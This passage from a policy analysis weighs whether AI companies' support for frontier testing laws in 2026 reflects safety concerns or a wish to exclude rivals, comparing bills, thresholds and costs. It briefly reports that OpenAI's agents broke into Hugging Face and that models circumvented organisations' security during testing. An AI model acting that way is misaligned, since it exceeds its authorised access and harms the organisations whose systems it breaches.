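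Anthropic may have written a bill it thought a Republican Congress could pass, or an opening offer it expected Democrats to strengthen. Even a company that sincerely feared catastrophe might prefer a weak law soon to a strong one that never came. But the draft weakens the case that Anthropic wants harsh rules whatever the consequences, because it would let the government block a model only in an emergency. The company's lobbyist had called for a broader power in Boston that September.

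The leaked draft gives little support to critics who accuse Anthropic of entry-barrier capture. A company that wanted to burden its rivals would have had good reason to demand expensive, licensed evaluators and broad blocking powers, and Anthropic left both out. Existing practice and cost avoidance explain the draft better. Even so, on blocking releases, Anthropic's private draft was stricter than the public blueprint of its main rival, OpenAI. The draft would let the government stop releases, a power the blueprint would deny to CAISI.

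### The December bills and the White House accord

By early December, Congress had stronger proposals before it, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, as it sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff of California, would create a full licensing regime, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think it would turn the administration's informal practice into law.

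The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican among its backers, goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and CAISI could require a developer to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. Emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, and most other provisions after 18 months.

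Each of these bills includes something that at least one company has argued against. MONITOR would revive the licensing that Altman requested in 2023 and that OpenAI's blueprint now rejects. SAFE comes closest to the aviation regulator in Amodei's essay, but gives officials far more discretion than Anthropic's framework or draft. By making companies' liability clearer, it would also strengthen the incentive that Zuckerberg says already keeps them careful. None of the bills offers the single national standard that OpenAI has sought since 2025.

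In September, Lehane wrote that OpenAI expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", even if the company would have designed it differently. He wanted Congress to act before it adjourned. If OpenAI keeps that promise, it should be willing to back at least one of these bills without first getting preemption.

The White House has preferred voluntary commitments. On September 29 President Trump signed an accord with leading AI companies. Reuters reported on December 3 that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the companies will have to choose auditors before they know the standards the auditors will apply.

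Signing the accord reveals little about a company's motives, as Meta's case shows. Zuckerberg had already called outside evaluation good practice and objected only to compulsory review, so he could join without changing his position. Companies that disagree about nearly every compulsory test could all sign it. The accord may still have some practical effect, because it brings in auditors a year before the Illinois requirement begins.

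### Why the companies turned towards mandates

In 2025, OpenAI and Google asked for federal preemption at a time when no federal proposal contained more than narrow standards. Anthropic asked mainly for transparency. By the end of June 2026, all three had published plans for federal oversight, and two of the plans included mandatory outside testing. The companies usually attribute the change to developments in the technology, while their critics suspect commercial motives. The dates help to distinguish between these explanations.

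The change began before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, but the break-in probably affected what OpenAI asked for later. In September, Lehane proposed requiring developers to notify any organisation whose security their models had circumvented during testing. That request closely matches the incident and would have been an odd one to think of otherwise.

New capabilities fit the June dates much better. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had backed transparency laws in 2025 because the form of the risks was still unclear, and that Mythos had since shown them to be real. The first half of this explanation matches the company's 2024 letter on SB 1047. He also lists New York's RAISE Act among the laws that Anthropic helped to pass, but doesn't mention that the company's policy chief had publicly criticised the bill.

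Lehane gave a similar reason for OpenAI's endorsements in California. But advances in capabilities can't be the whole explanation, because the companies drew different conclusions from them. Google had seen similar advances and proposed an outside check on procedure. Meta was also training frontier models, and it rejected pre-release review altogether.

Public pressure was strong by September. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition ranging from Public Citizen to the Institute for Family Studies demanded mandatory government standards, asked for independent evaluations, and warned Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. This pressure followed that summer's incidents, which the letter cited, so it can't have caused the June proposals. It may help explain why OpenAI, whose agents had been responsible for the worst known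 incident, endorsed part of the FRONTIER Act the day before the letter.

The companies' alternatives had also changed since the year before. In 2025 a federal testing law would have been a new burden. By June 2026 California and New York had enacted their laws and Illinois was close to doing so. OpenAI's blueprint would base a federal law on those states' requirements and preempt state rules on the same risks. That would be a good deal for a company that already had to meet most of the requirements, even if nothing about AI had changed. It is also what the cost-avoidance account predicts.

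The informal federal controls gave Anthropic and OpenAI another reason to seek a federal law, but mostly after June 12. Both companies had published their plans by then, and only the White House's objection to the wider Mythos preview had come earlier. The controls therefore explain the plans less well than they explain Lehane's complaint in July and the role Anthropic's October draft gave the courts.

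Meta faced the same advances in AI, public mood and state laws as the other companies, yet it did not ask for compulsory testing. One possible reason is that Anthropic and OpenAI had lost time on the market because of the reported interventions. Another is conviction. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom*, pointed out that Altman and Amodei had worried publicly about runaway AI since the 2010s and Zuckerberg had not. With so few companies to compare, the record can't show which reason mattered more.

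One request from 2026 fits the exclusion account. In September Altman, Amodei and Musk all called for "pacing" the development of AI. Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg opposed this. A slowdown that bound everyone could preserve the leaders' advantage over smaller developers. But the three men run competing companies, and a slowdown would also reduce the chance of whichever was behind to catch up. Musk and Altman had spent years in court and in public trying to damage each other's companies, so a shared fear, or a shared wish to look responsible after a bad summer, is a more likely motive than a shared plan to protect their market position.

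## Which rivals the supported rules would burden

A testing law can shut out a competitor only if it covers that competitor. Nearly all the laws and bills described so far exempt most AI companies, usually through two thresholds, one for the number of computing operations used to train a model and one for the developer's revenue or spending.

### Who the laws cover

The table compares the thresholds for the main duties with those Anthropic proposed in June 2026. Most of the state and EU figures come from CSIS. Its computing figure for Massachusetts refers to S. 2630, an earlier bill than the one the Senate passed.

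| Rule | Computing operations used in training | Money threshold |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | More than 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 | Same as SB 53 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier models | Revenue above $500 million |
| Massachusetts Senate provision | More than 10^26 in S. 2630 | Revenue above $500 million |
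| FRONTIER Act, July text, audits | More than 10^26 | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending |
| FRONTIER Act, July text, licensed verifiers | More than 10^26 | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10^25, or designation by the AI Office | None |
| Anthropic's framework | More than 10^25 | More than $500 million in yearly AI revenue, or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending |

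In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI had estimates for only three models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, according to CSIS: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About 15 others fell between 10^25 and 10^26. The true number above 10^26 is almost certainly higher, because leading models now take roughly 10^27 operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Transformer expected SB 53's main duties to apply to Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Microsoft and Amazon far exceed the laws' revenue thresholds, so they would be covered as soon as they trained a large enough model.

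Mistral is probably the independent challenger closest to the American thresholds. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told French lawmakers that the company was aiming for €1 billion in revenue by the end of 2026, according to French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI CEO Mensch to French lawmakers*. That would exceed the state laws' $500 million revenue threshold, but the laws would apply only if Mistral had also trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's list includes no such model from Mistral, Cohere or the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The EU's rules are more likely to cover all three because their computing threshold is ten times lower and they have no revenue test.

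A pending Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, would extend to cheaper models. It would cover a developer that had spent more than $5 million on computing for one model and more than $100 million across its models in the past year. CSIS thinks the drafters had DeepSeek's R1 in mind, which reportedly cost about $6 million to train, but CSIS doesn't connect the low threshold with any company's lobbying.

### Requests to move the thresholds

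Legislators first set SB 53's revenue threshold at $100 million, which matched a figure suggested in Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI*. The paper also suggested a threshold of about $1 billion in yearly research or capital spending and invited start-ups to comment. Legislators raised the revenue threshold to $500 million around the end of August 2025. Transformer reported the increase but not who had asked for it, and no published letter shows who did.

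The increase exempted every developer with revenue between $100 million and $500 million. Those are the companies that an incumbent trying to hold back challengers would most want the law to cover. Anthropic endorsed the bill after the change, and by June 2026 it had adopted the $500 million figure in its own framework.

But Anthropic also proposed a computing threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the state laws. When the company's draft bill leaked in October with the same threshold, David Sacks objected that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On November 30, Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, argued that better-funded laboratories could absorb the costs more easily than small ones.

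Sacks is right that the lower compute threshold could matter. On Epoch AI's May estimates, lowering it from 10^26 to 10^25 would raise the number of models above it from three to about 18. More developers also exceed a fixed threshold each year as computing gets cheaper. But his prediction about Silicon Valley depends on the financial threshold. Under the June framework, a start-up with $200 million in AI revenue and $300 million in research spending would be exempt however large its model was. If the October draft kept that condition, the bill would exempt nearly all start-ups.

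Hashim (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft also let evaluators certify themselves. Self-certification would have kept compliance cheap for the start-ups Sacks was worried about.

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, would cover some challengers that Anthropic's framework would spare. A young laboratory might earn $20 million a year, spend $400 million a year on AI and have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Over three years it would earn $60 million and spend $1.2 billion, enough to require a yearly audit under the bill's July text. Anthropic's framework and SB 53's main duties would both exempt it. Officials could narrow the bill's coverage by raising its thresholds through regulation, but lowering them would take a new vote. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, said the bill focused on a "handful of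 companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

OpenAI has used nearly the same phrase. In September Lehane wrote that frontier safety rules should apply to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" and leave out start-ups, small developers and researchers far from the frontier. He didn't propose a number. The clearest industry argument for wider coverage is still the trade associations' 2025 complaint that SB 53 spared small developers, and those associations opposed the bill.

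### A worked example of the cost

Suppose, for illustration, that a testing programme costs $5 million a year whatever the developer's size. A company with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 1% of it on testing. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.956 billion, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, or about $68 billion a year at the same rate. A company of that size would spend less than 0.01% of its revenue on testing, so the burden as a share of revenue would be more than 130 times heavier for the smaller company.

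A start-up with $400 million in revenue would pay nothing under the state laws, so the cost falls hardest on companies that have just crossed the revenue threshold. These are also the companies most likely to become serious competitors. The best argument that testing laws protect incumbents is that they burden these companies, rather than the common claim that they crush start-ups.

But spending 1% of revenue on testing is unlikely to make such a company leave the market. The company must already have the money to train a frontier model, and a model at SB 1047's threshold cost at least $100 million to train, 20 times the price of the testing. If the challenger stays, its larger competitors have paid for their own testing and gained almost nothing.

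The programme would take a larger share of revenue under the FRONTIER Act's lower threshold. A laboratory that earned just over $50 million in three years averages about $17 million a year, and a $5 million programme would take 30% of that. But to qualify, the laboratory would also have to be spending at least $333 million a year on AI, mostly with investors' money, and the programme would add only 1.5% to that spending. Investors willing to lose $300 million a year on a laboratory would be unlikely to abandon it over another $5 million. A long delay or a forced change to the product could do much more damage than the programme's cost.

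### Government purchases and certification

Some of the companies' requests could hurt competitors without making them pay for tests. In its June blueprint, OpenAI asked that federal agencies be banned from using frontier AI on government systems and devices unless it had gone through "a recognized safety evaluation." Agencies would also have to stop buying products that rely on unevaluated frontier models for sensitive work.

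OpenAI already had a testing agreement with CAISI, so this rule would add little burden for it. A competitor without an evaluation would lose the federal government as a customer, and Meta had no known agreement at the time. OpenAI also wanted evaluators to examine each system as deployed, with its safeguards, instead of the underlying model alone. That suits a closed developer, which could have one service evaluated and then sell it to many agencies. Different contractors might run the same open-weight model with different safeguards, and each version might need its own evaluation.

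OpenAI's proposal could be especially awkward for a newcomer if CAISI had a backlog. A developer could release a model to the public if CAISI missed its deadline, but the procurement ban has no matching exception, so the same model might stay off government systems until somebody evaluated it.

This request fits the exclusion account more closely than any of OpenAI's others, because it would burden OpenAI little and could burden others heavily. Still, the government has an obvious reason not to run untested systems on its own computers, and a competitor could remove the obstacle by getting its model tested. CAISI could even test an open-weight model without the developer's help. OpenAI also asked Congress to fund CAISI properly and support new assessment organisations, which would shorten the wait for testing, and a company trying to delay its rivals would not want that.

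In July Altman suggested a much broader scheme in the Financial Times. As Axios described it, an international forum led by the United States would certify countries, companies and safety standards, and would use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply. An uncertified developer could be unable to sell in several countries at once, which would be a far more serious barrier than a $5 million fee. But Altman gave only an outline, with no bill or entry criteria, so it is impossible to tell how hard certification would be for a new company.

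### Copying, chips and Chinese models

Closed developers also want governments to act against distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation can be legitimate, as when a company uses its large model to train a smaller one, but it can also let a competitor copy much of an expensive model's ability through an ordinary customer account. Anthropic's framework would create channels for covered developers to report suspected copying to the government and to each other. A small developer below the thresholds might therefore be reported without being able to see the reports.

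In its July statement on open weights, Anthropic said it was concerned about China, arguing that distillation lets Chinese laboratories build better models than their chip supply would otherwise permit and brings them within a few months of the American frontier. The company has an equally clear commercial reason to object, since a cheap copy of Claude competes with Claude. Stopping the copying would cost Anthropic almost nothing, so the request doesn't help show which reason motivates the company.

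An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act covered models distilled from larger covered models at a computing cost of at least $5 million. CSIS thinks the clause was probably a response to DeepSeek. It would have applied to much smaller developers than the final law does, and legislators removed it.

OpenAI and Anthropic also support tighter export controls on advanced chips. These controls would hold back Chinese competitors directly, but they have little to do with whether testing rules shut smaller American or European firms out of the market.

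In July 2026, reports circulated that American officials were considering barring US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Some observers accused Anthropic of favouring a ban to protect its business, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*. Amodei replied that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models".

Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that Amodei asked instead for chip controls, action against large-scale distillation and mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. A bad test result could hurt an open-weight developer more than a closed one, because the open-weight developer couldn't obey an order to restrict a model already in use.

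The FRONTIER Act's definitions reflect this difference by listing the publication of an existing model's weights as an example of a substantial modification, which calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. This places an extra burden on releasing open models, but a defensible one, because the published weights do not include the safeguards that run on the developer's servers. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) found Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible, but warned that restricting access might favour large AI companies and would not stop sophisticated attackers.

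### The open-weights letter

The dispute over Chinese models prompted the letter that Jensen Huang shared on July 24. Willison (2026) recorded in *Open letters about AI development* that it grew from 25 signatories to 235 by August 2, and he read it as an attempt to prevent government restrictions on open models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists Amazon, Musk's SpaceX, Mistral, Cohere, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Andreessen Horowitz alongside OpenAI, Google and Meta, but not Anthropic.

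The signatories argued that open models give start-ups and universities something to build on without "paying frontier-model prices for every task". They conceded that developers lose control of weights after publishing them, but said that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They asked for targeted measures against unlawful copying through distillation and warned against sweeping restrictions on the technique. Amodei's position was closer to theirs than the publicity suggested. He agreed that open models can widen access, increase competition and give customers more control, but disagreed mainly about whether openness makes AI safer.

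The letter endorses evaluating models and trying to break their safeguards, though it prefers protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". A company could quote that phrase against a law that requires tests before any harm has occurred. OpenAI evidently didn't read it that way, since it asked Congress for compulsory evaluations both before and after signing. Lehane explained the two positions in September by writing that safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name".

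If the leading closed developers had agreed to use safety rules against open-weight rivals, OpenAI and Google would probably have stayed off the list, as Anthropic did. Their signatures are only weak evidence against such an agreement, because the two companies gave up nothing by signing and OpenAI joined only after many of its customers and partners had. Many signatories also had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers to run them, so all three can profit from free models that other companies pay to train.

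### Objections from exempt and covered companies

Cohere's co-founder Nick Frosst explained his company's signature in a post quoted by BetaKit. The people who use AI should control it, he wrote, "otherwise it's just another piece of tech oligarchy control". Mensch denounced OpenAI's and Anthropic's calls for regulation as "fear marketing" that would end up "solidifying monopolies", according to a franceinfo headline relayed by PulseAugur's *Mistral AI CEO slams US rivals' fear marketing on AI regulation*.

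By available estimates, neither company has a model large enough for the American state laws to apply, so their objections can't be about current compliance costs. They may expect to grow past the thresholds, or fear that legislators will lower them. They also compete with companies that advertise their caution, and customers frightened about AI may prefer those companies. These are reasonable business concerns, but a company can have them about a law it never has to pay to comply with. In Europe, where Mistral is more likely to face binding duties, it signed the Code of Practice.

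The laws would affect Andreessen Horowitz and Replit less directly. Replit's products let people build software with AI, and its president, Michele Catasta, says in Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) that a ban on Chinese models would set an awful precedent. He was defending his choice of suppliers. A testing law for frontier developers would affect that choice only if it led those suppliers to stop publishing their models. The thresholds matter to Andreessen Horowitz mainly because a successful company in its portfolio might one day cross them.

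The large companies answer these critics by pointing to the exemptions. Lehane wrote that public standards would reduce the concentration of power, because the leading laboratories currently set most of their own rules. Similar arguments from Anthropic did not persuade Sacks, who in August accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers and are notorious for their queues. Kahn (2026) countered in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* that many industries thrive under safety regulation. That is true of industries as a whole, but it doesn't show that small firms in them do as well as large ones.

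Objections from covered companies would be more useful evidence, but in the United States most of those companies are very large. Meta's resistance to compulsory review and Google's to the Massachusetts provisions show that some of the firms bound by the rules do not welcome them, but neither is a small challenger that a $5 million programme could drive out. xAI comes closest to being a covered challenger, having started in 2023, well after OpenAI and Anthropic. Musk endorsed SB 1047, and xAI later signed the EU Code's safety chapter.
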